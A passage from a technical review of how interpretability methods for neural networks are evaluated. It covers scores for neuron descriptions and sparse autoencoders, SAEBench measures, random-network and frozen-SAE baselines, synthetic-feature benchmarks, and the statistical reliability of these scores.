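If the changes are 0.02 and 0.05, the score is 0.6. This method gives more weight to activations that affect the output, but it doesn't test whether anyone can predict the effect from the description. It also takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found was a reasonable substitute.

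*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* used interchange interventions to test whether neurons have the effects their descriptions imply. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a group of neurons represents the year, copying their activations from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions did about as well as random ones. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the concept in the test inputs did much better, so the network did contain neurons with the expected effect, but the descriptions were not a reliable way to find them.

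Some units are easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. To score a description $z$ of such an effect, they generate text with and without an intervention on the latent, and measure how much more likely the description becomes to a language model that reads the altered text:

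$$S = \mathbb{E}[\log p(z \mid \text{text with intervention})] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(z \mid \text{text without})]$$

A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat the same few words, which is easy to describe whatever the latent normally does. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some latents that seem uninterpretable may need a different kind of description.

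*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of describing a unit in words. The first uses the inputs that activate the unit most. The second lists the words that the unit's direction promotes most directly. The third increases the unit's activation and records which words become more likely. Descriptions from the second and third methods predicted the unit's effect on the output better than those from the first, and were often nearly as good at predicting what activates the unit. Combining all three methods gave the best results on both tests.

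## Scores for sparse-autoencoder features and their random baselines

An explanation score tests a latent and its written description together, so a low score may mean only that the description is poor. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* raises this problem and adapts existing tests so that they need no description. Many other SAE scores also need no description. They measure how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations, how similar a latent's activating inputs are to each other, or how useful the latents are for a task. Several of these scores stay high even when part of the SAE, or the whole network under study, is random.

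### Reconstruction and sparsity

The usual measure of an SAE's sparsity is $L_0$, the average number of latents active on an input. The usual measure of how accurately it reconstructs activations is explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction, and $\bar{x}$ is the average of $x$ over all inputs. Suppose a layer's activations are (4, 0) on half of the inputs and (0, 4) on the rest. The average is (2, 2), and its squared distance from each is 8. If the SAE outputs (3, 0) and (0, 3), its squared error is 1 on every input, so the explained variance is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875.

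Reconstruction accuracy and sparsity mean little on their own. Principal component analysis, which only rotates the axes, can reconstruct every input perfectly, but it needs about as many active latents as the layer has neurons. At the other extreme, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) note in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct everything with an $L_0$ of 1, but researchers would learn nothing about the network from it. Researchers therefore compare SAEs at similar levels of sparsity.

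A third score, loss recovered, measures how well a language model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations:

$$\frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its loss with the layer's activations set to zero. If these are 3, 3.8 and 11, the score is 7.2/8, or 0.9. The reconstruction has raised the loss by 0.8, which means that the model typically gives the right token less than half the probability it did before. The score is still high because setting a whole layer to zero raises the loss far more.

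Reconstruction is also a poor guide to other qualities. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs. TopK SAEs keep the $k$ most active latents on each input, while BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of $k$ per input across a batch. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, so the first few latents have to reconstruct the activations without the rest. At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of the benchmark's eight measures.

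### Similarity of the inputs that activate a latent

If a latent responds to only one concept, the inputs that activate it should resemble each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) turns this idea into the MonoSemanticity score. A separate image network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$. The score averages this similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the latent:

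$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

where $a_n$ is the latent's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but the reported scores of up to 1.00 only make sense if one divides by the weights.) Suppose two photographs of koalas have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to a photograph of a lamp. A latent with activations of 1 and 0.8 on the koalas and 0.1 on the lamp scores 0.75. If its activation on the lamp were 1, it would score 0.35.

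To check the score against human judgement, the study showed people the top images of two units and asked which set was more focused on a single concept. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement rose from 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 94% when they differed by more than 0.8, so a small difference in score is weak evidence of which unit people would find more focused.

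The highest score of any original neuron in the image-text model CLIP was 0.01. BatchTopK SAEs with the same number of latents reached 0.57 to 0.73, and SAEs 64 times as wide reached 1.00. Part of this gap probably comes from the rescaling. If a neuron's activations run from −5 to 5, an image with an activation of 0 gets a value of 0.5. When most images are near 0, they dominate the average, even if the strongest activations are all on koalas. An SAE latent is exactly zero on most images, so it avoids this problem whether or not it is more specific to one concept. A wider SAE also has more latents to take the maximum over, and a latent active on just two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1.

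A latent's score also depends on the image network used to measure similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that two random images have an average similarity of 0.52 in CLIP but only 0.07 in DINOv3, a network trained on images alone. A latent that responded to random images would therefore score about 0.5 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3.

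Their alternative needs no second network. It describes each image by the set of latents active on it, counting a latent as active when its activation is above its average in training. For each latent, it takes pairs of images that activate the latent and averages the IoU of their sets. For example, a "wings" latent might be active on two images of birds. If their sets are {wings, beak, feathers, sky} and {wings, beak, feathers, branch}, the IoU is 3/5, or 0.6. If the second image instead showed an aeroplane, with the set {wings, runway, wheels}, the IoU would be 1/6, or about 0.17.

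In 16 of 18 SAEs trained on DINOv3, the correlation between the two scores was above 0.75. The correlation varied more for CLIP, where Filus and Pokuciński argue that the similarity of all embeddings to one another inflates the MonoSemanticity score. But both scores measure the overall similarity of the images that activate a latent, which is not quite the same as whether those images share one concept. A latent that responded only to red would score badly on both because it would be active on cars, apples and dresses, while one that responded to two unrelated things that usually appear together would score well.

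Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, acknowledge this difficulty with abstract concepts and use two scores instead of one. They take the images that activate a unit most, crop them to the relevant part, and compute their embeddings. "Clarity" is the average similarity over all pairs. To measure "polysemanticity", they sort the embeddings into two clusters, add up each cluster, and compute

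$$1 - \cos(v_1, v_2)$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two sums. Suppose a unit's top four images are two identical koalas and two identical lamps, and a koala has a similarity of 0 to a lamp. Two of the six pairs have a similarity of 1, so the clarity is 0.33, while the polysemanticity is 1. If every pair had a similarity of 0.33 instead, the clarity would be the same but the polysemanticity would be only 0.5, since there would be no clear division into two groups. Dreyer and colleagues also considered measuring how much clarity improves when they split the images into clusters, but that version did worse in their user study.

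They also measure redundancy by averaging each unit's highest similarity to any other unit. They warn that two units can be redundant in meaning but not in function. For instance, a zebra's stripes and a striped fish's look alike, but a network that has to tell the animals apart may use them very differently.

### Latents with the largest share of the activation

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* tests a latent over its full range of activations by giving a language model the latent's description and three passages, one each from its low, medium and high activations. The language model ranks the passages by activation, and the score is the share of rankings it gets exactly right, compared with 17% for random guessing.

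This ranking test can detect errors that the usual yes-or-no tests miss. For 80 synthetic features, the study compared a correct description with one that swapped the causes of medium and high activations. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, whereas yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22. Both descriptions agree on whether the feature is active at all, so a yes-or-no test provides little information for telling them apart.

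The study then tested whether the latents that contribute most to an SAE's activations also score highest. It defines a latent's dominance as its average share of the total activation. If three latents have activations of 6, 3 and 1 on an input, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap was widest in BatchTopK SAEs, at 5.9 points, but in two of the seven designs the dominant latents scored slightly higher than the rest.

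A gap of 2.3 points is small, and how the scores are averaged matters more. In a typical SAE, the ten latents that are active most often supply about 8% of the activation on each input. If the SAE has 16,000 latents, those ten make up only 0.06% of an ordinary average, so a researcher could report a high average even if all ten were uninterpretable.

Dominant latents were also more likely to be near-duplicates. Among pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, the top quarter appeared 1.64 times as often as expected from its size. In one example, a latent was active on 316 tokens of "the", and another on 57 tokens of words such as "their" and "whose". Only 7 tokens activated both, but their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the network's activations made the same word more likely. Each latent appears to have a clear meaning if one sees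 only the inputs that activate it, but the SAE has split one effect between two contexts.

### The SAEBench measures

Barez and colleagues list reconstruction, loss recovered and absorption as the typical scores for SAEs. SAEBench combines eight measures, five of which use labelled concepts. The other three are loss recovered, a score for written descriptions, and unlearning, which tests whether suppressing latents can remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model without harming its other knowledge.

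Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. For each of 35 tasks, such as identifying a text's language, it picks the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, and trains a linear probe on them. The main results use $k = 1$.

Absorption happens when a specific latent replaces a general latent on some of the inputs where the general one should be active. If an SAE has latents for "pig" and "mammal", both should be active on the word "pig". But training rewards sparsity, and the SAE can be sparser if the second latent represents "mammals except pigs". SAEBench tests for absorption with the first letters of words. A latent for "starts with S" might be active on 95% of such words and, for no apparent reason, inactive on the rest. For each word, SAEBench measures how much each latent contributes to the direction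 that a probe uses for the letter, and calculates the share that comes from latents other than the main ones. If the main latents contribute 1 and the others 3, the absorption is 0.75.

Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier. All the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. Researchers set the latents most closely linked to gender to zero and test the classifier on data with all four combinations:

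$$\frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

$A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession alone. If removing the latents raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is 95%, the score is 0.43.

Targeted probe perturbation is a similar test for several classes. It trains a probe for each class, then sets the latents most relevant to one class to zero. The score is the drop in accuracy of that class's probe minus the average drop for the other probes. If that class's probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 3 on average, the score is 0.17.

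RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact without changing others. For example, researchers copy selected latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the first fact changes and how often the others stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because the first fact would never change and the others would always stay the same.

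These measures often conflict. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000, the loss-recovered and description scores generally improved, but absorption got worse in every design and spurious correlation removal got worse in most. Matryoshka SAEs were the main exception. Their absorption worsened only slightly, and they generally got better at removing spurious correlations. No level of sparsity was best on every measure. These conflicts are a good reason not to combine the eight measures into one score, since any weighting would be arbitrary.

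### SAEs trained on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a score for learned concepts should be much lower for it than for a trained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of them. One version was the network before any training. In two others, they replaced either all the trained weights or all except the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input and output) with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they ran the trained network on noise, using a new random vector each time a token appeared.

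They scored 100 latents per SAE with the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the trained and randomised versions had similar scores, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also much closer between the trained and randomised versions than between either and the control. In the smallest models, however, the randomised versions had lower description scores than the trained ones, which fits an earlier finding that such scores could distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

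Heap and colleagues found that the latents themselves differed between the trained and randomised networks. They used entropy to measure how each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. A latent that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained network, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised networks, entropy was usually lower and did not rise in this way, and the latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

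This helps to explain the high scores. A random network still gives each token a consistent pattern of activations, so an SAE can learn a latent for the word "the", and a language model can easily describe it. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few concept directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

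$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions change, but the same few entries of $z$ stay active, so an SAE may be able to find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, even when given plain noise, but they don't settle which effect matters more.

A latent for "the" responds to one thing, and its description predicts its activations, so the description score isn't exactly wrong in these cases. But a high average isn't evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned. A score with a known answer can better distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that, in the earlier study of board games, SAEs extracted considerably more structure from a trained chess network than from a random one, although they caution that board positions differ from language in many ways.

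Karvonen and colleagues made their own comparison of TopK SAEs on trained and untrained versions of Pythia-1B. The SAEs for the trained version scored much higher on sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and a measure of how well the SAE preserves the model's predictions, but only slightly higher on the description score. On sparse probing, the SAEs for the untrained version did about as well as the network's own activations, or worse. These results suggest that without learned structure, it is harder to score well on measures that use labelled concepts.

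Targeted probe perturbation is the exception, because the untrained network scored higher. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the measure compares changes in accuracy within one network, and probes on the untrained network start out less accurate. In the sparse-probing tasks, for example, a probe on all the activations was 94% accurate for the trained network and 84% for the untrained one. The warning is fair, but it doesn't explain why the untrained network scored higher, since a less accurate probe has less accuracy to lose. Perhaps the untrained network's probes rely on a few telltale words, each with its own latent, so that removing 20 latents disables one probe without affecting the others. A trained network may spread the same concept over many more latents. If so, the score partly reflects how simple the representations are, and a higher score isn't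 always better.

### Synthetic data with 3,200 features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right directions. They generated 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 present in each vector, and trained four designs of SAE on them. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and an $L_0$ of 20, to match the data. A feature's recovery is its highest cosine similarity with any latent's direction, and the study uses 0.8 as the threshold for a good match.

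In the first version of the data, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns an activation threshold for each latent) and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features; BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible. The other three had found different directions that reconstruct the data fairly well.

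In the second version, some features were thousands of times as common as others, which is more like real language. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The second result is less damning than it sounds. The frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose imply that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, while the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE that learned only the common features would therefore describe much of what occurs in the data. This reasoning doesn't apply to the first result, where every feature mattered equally. The uneven frequencies also mean that explained variance can't show whether an SAE has found the rare features, which may be the ones a researcher is looking for.

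### Freezing parts of the SAE

On a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that could learn less. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction.

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Training can only adjust when each latent is active.
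- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions. Training can change them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- The frozen encoder has random weights for reading the activations. Training can adjust the threshold for each latent and the directions in the decoder.

They trained all of these on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents each. The table gives their averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an $L_0$ of 160.

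| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues report a description score of 0.87 for their baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs, from a single run with 200 latents per SAE. The baselines scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts with RAVEL. The researchers conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability, sparse probing and fact editing, so high scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

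That conclusion is right, but "match" is too strong. The probing figure comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the editing figure from the soft-frozen-decoder baseline, and no single baseline came close on everything. The study compared trained SAEs with their baselines in 30 cases, covering two designs and three layers from two language models. The trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 cases, on sparse probing in 21 and on RAVEL in 20.

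The gaps also look different when compared with the score for doing nothing. A RAVEL edit that has no effect scores about 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to failure, although the soft-frozen decoder's result is a real success. In the other two layers, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the test could hardly have distinguished good SAEs from bad ones. For sparse probing, Karvonen and colleagues found that the best single activation of the same layer, without an SAE, has an accuracy of about 0.65. The trained SAE improves on that by only 0.07, and the frozen decoder achieves more than half of that improvement.

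### How random the baselines are

Sparse probing and the description score depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. The encoder is still trained in both versions with a frozen decoder, so those baselines show that the scores don't depend on a latent's direction, but do not show that random latents score well. The baseline with a frozen encoder is the fairer test of these two scores, and it does clearly worse. Its probing accuracy of 0.64 is no better than that of a single raw activation, and only about 30% of its latents had a description score above 0.7.

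The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it seems, because its latents can still learn a lot. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given concept's direction is below $10^{-315}$, but a latent can be useful without pointing exactly along a concept. When the required similarity to the start was 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.31, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and the RAVEL score from 0.73 to 0.68.

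Random directions may also pick up real structure in the data. If Gemma's training has already separated sports articles from legal ones, many directions will distinguish between them to some extent. With 73,728 latents to choose from, one is likely to do so quite well. Korznikov and colleagues similarly say that the size of the dictionary alone can inflate sparse-probing scores. The best frozen decoder had a further advantage, because they drew its random directions to match the spread of Gemma's real activations.

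On this reading, the latents of a frozen SAE can be meaningful and their scores accurate. But the scores don't support the stronger claim that an SAE's directions are the ones the network uses, since very different directions score nearly as well. Comparison with a random network shows how much of a score comes from the text and the network's design, while comparison with a frozen SAE shows how much comes from having many latents to choose from. If a new SAE clearly beat both baselines, that would be much better evidence than a high score alone, which is why Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new design.

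### SAE probes and ordinary probes

An SAE that beats random baselines may still be less useful than a simpler method. A researcher who has labelled examples of a concept can instead train a linear probe on the original activations. Such a probe is far more accurate than a single latent in most SAEs, though it has the advantage of using every activation.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They trained probes on SAE latents and on ordinary activations under conditions where an SAE might help, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. The SAE probes did better on some datasets. But adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing the best method for each dataset gave no consistent improvement over the ordinary methods alone.

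Supervised methods also score higher than SAEs at editing. Karvonen and colleagues trained an intervention directly on the RAVEL task, without an SAE, and it scored 0.87, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAEs in the table above.

These comparisons all use concepts that somebody has already labelled. The main attraction of an SAE is that, unlike an ordinary probe, it might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. Such concepts have no labels, so neither sparse probing nor RAVEL can measure how well an SAE finds them.

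## Synthetic features with a known answer

Synthetic data lets a researcher judge whether each SAE latent is right or wrong. The researcher chooses a set of feature directions, generates activations from them, and trains an SAE on the activations alone, as Korznikov and colleagues did with 3,200 random directions. More realistic synthetic data can also be used to test the scores, by checking whether they rank SAEs in the right order.

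### Generating an activation

Researchers make synthetic data by using the SAE formula in reverse. They choose the directions and their strengths on each input, with most strengths set to zero, then multiply each direction by its strength and add up the results, plus a constant. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, mostly used 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly three active at a time. Data this simple leaves out much of what makes real concepts hard to separate. In real data, "poodle" never occurs without "dog", some concepts are far more common than others, and many tend to occur together.

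Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, include all of these complications in a standard set of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They draw each activation in four steps:

1. Draw a number for each feature from a bell curve, with weak correlations between features. The feature is active if its number is above a threshold that depends on how common the feature should be. For a feature with a 2.5% chance of being active, the threshold is 1.96.
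2. Draw a strength for each active feature, with an average between 4 and 5.
3. Apply the hierarchy. It consists of 128 trees with 10,880 features in total, and each parent has four children. Switch off any feature whose parent is off. If several children of one parent are active, keep one at random. Then scale each child's strength by how strong its parent is on this input.
4. Multiply each direction by its strength, and add up the results and the constant.

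The third step would make child features too rare, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compensate in the first step. If a child should be active on 2% of inputs and its parent on 10%, they draw the child with probability 20%, plus a correction for competition between siblings. The target frequencies range from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, and about 34 features are active at a time.

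With so many features in 768 dimensions, some overlap is inevitable. On average, a feature's highest cosine similarity to any other feature is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a language model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they expect real language models to have more features than any SAE has latents. Even a perfect SAE of this size would miss three-quarters of the features.

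### Scores for direction and activity

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well an SAE's directions match the true ones. It pairs latents with features, using each at most once, in whichever way gives the highest total similarity:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} |\cos(w_j, d_i)|$$

where $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of features, $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The other score is the F1 of each latent as a detector of the feature closest to it in direction, averaged over all latents.

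Suppose three features, A, B and C, are at right angles to each other. Each is active on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and an SAE has learned three latents.

| Latent | Similarity to A, B, C | Active on | F1 for closest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 80 inputs, all with A | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 120 inputs, 60 of them with A | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 300 inputs, including all 100 with C | 0.50 |

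Latent 2 is closest to A, but A is a better match for latent 1, so MCC pairs latent 2 with B. The MCC is (1 + 0.6 + 1)/3, or 0.87. The average F1 is 0.64. F1 allows several latents to be matched to the same feature, so an SAE could score well with many latents for the same few features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also report uniqueness, which is the number of features that are closest to at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. Uniqueness is 2/3 here.

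The practical minimum MCC is above 0. A random direction in the benchmark would have a similarity of about 0.15 to the closest of the 16,384 features, so an untrained SAE should score close to 0.15.

Latent 3 points in exactly the right direction but is active on 200 inputs without C. A latent can also point in the right direction but stay inactive when its feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network that represented 22 features in 8 dimensions, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 to it. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matching latents were never active when their feature was present, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained one. Some of these inactive latents had a similarity of almost exactly 1.

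One cause is that networks can store two features in opposite directions along one axis, which works well if the features are rarely active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a decoder with a ReLU can then recover both features almost perfectly, while a linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. An SAE latent along this axis is active for only one of the two features, but its absolute similarity to both is 1. MCC also uses absolute values, but it pairs latents with features one to one, so a single latent can't count twice.

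### What SynthSAEBench found

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five SAE designs at different levels of sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but reconstructed activations poorly. Their results on SAEBench were similar. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored similarly on every metric. Allowing more latents to be active raised recall and lowered precision.

The best design reached an average F1 of only about 0.88, whereas linear probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. The probes had the advantage of labels, but their success shows that the activations contained the information needed to detect these features.

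The gap in F1 is more likely to come from the SAE's size than from the form of its encoder. The SAE has to reconstruct activations made from 16,384 features with only 4,096 latents, which rewards latents that mix several features. O'Neill and colleagues proved that an ordinary SAE's encoder, which applies one linear step and then a simple non-linear function, can't recover every sparse combination of features exactly, even when a slower algorithm could. With 16 latents and 8 dimensions, the 16 values that enter the non-linear function can vary in only 8 independent ways. But a linear probe with a threshold has the same form, so this limit can't explain much of the gap.

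The most surprising result is that Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1. These SAEs select latents one at a time. They find the latent whose direction best fits the activations, subtract its contribution, and repeat the process on what remains.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, the other designs explained less of the variance, while Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more but had lower MCC and F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit SAEs exploit the noise from overlapping features.

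For example, let feature A be (1, 0), B be (0, 1) and C be (0.71, 0.71). If A and B are both active with a strength of 1, the activations are (1, 1). Even with the correct dictionary, Matching Pursuit picks C first, with a strength of 1.41, and C alone reconstructs the activations perfectly. The SAE therefore activates one feature that was absent and misses the two that were present.

MCC and F1 can also move in opposite directions. When feature strengths varied more, MCC rose for every design because the directions were easier to find, but F1 fell because weak activations were hard to tell from noise.

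Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails when features are linear directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model. This is reasonable but not certain, since the synthetic data could be harder in other ways, such as having more overlap or a stricter hierarchy. They also report that the benchmark reproduces several results from real language models, including the success of Matryoshka SAEs. However, the ranking of designs hardly changed when they varied the correlations, frequencies and depth of the hierarchy. That makes the ranking more trustworthy, but it also means the match with real models is weak evidence for any particular choice of these settings.

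### Board games

Board games are a compromise between invented features and ordinary text. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on networks that had learned to predict chess or Othello moves from lists of moves. The researchers know the position of every piece, but the network has to infer it from the moves.

They used two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. For coverage, they found the latent with the highest F1 for each board property, such as "there is a white knight on f3", and averaged these F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they found all latents with a precision of at least 0.95 for each property and predicted that the property was present whenever any of those latents was active. They then computed the F1 of the predicted board on new games. The table gives the best result for each method.

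| Game and score | SAE on a random network | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Coverage can be low when reconstruction is high because several latents may each detect only some instances of the same property. If ten latents each detect a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, with no false positives, each has an F1 of only 0.18, but together they detect all of those positions.

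In synthetic data, this would be a mistake. Here we can't tell whether it is, because we know the state of the board but not the network's own features, which may well be common arrangements of pieces instead of single pieces. Karvonen and colleagues found that latents usually tracked properties relative to the player about to move, such as "my king is pinned" instead of "the white king is pinned". They therefore had to use only activations from just before White's move. Otherwise, the latents would have seemed to match the wrong properties half of the time.

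SAEs with 8,192 latents had better coverage and board reconstruction than SAEs with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on the older metrics, loss recovered and sparsity.

### The smallest reliable difference

Chanin (2026) audited six SAEBench measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Chanin co-authored both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench.

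The first test was whether a measure gives the same SAE the same score twice. Chanin ran each measure five times, with different random seeds, on a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. If single runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. With $s$ estimated from only five runs, the smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level is

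$$2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

where 2.776 comes from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. In the table, "latents" means the number that a probe may use or that the test removes.

| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
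| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Description score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For targeted probe perturbation at its usual setting of 10 latents, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself.

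These thresholds are rough, since the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Averaging several runs for each SAE lowers the thresholds. With five runs each, Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about 1.5$s$, although the value in the text is 1.0$s$.

### Two scores that fall during training

Chanin also trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, sparse probing, RAVEL and the description score improved throughout. Scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell when the test removed 500 latents.

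The targeted probe perturbation score rose during training for all four SAEs when the test removed up to 10 latents, and fell for all four when it removed 50 or more. The spurious correlation removal score fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at that test's usual setting of 10 latents, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens of training.

Chanin regards this as a clear sign that the measures are faulty, because they imply that less training makes a better SAE. It is a strong hint but not proof, because the SAEs could in principle have become worse at separating concepts as they trained, even though their reconstruction improved. Matching Pursuit SAEs show that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better features.

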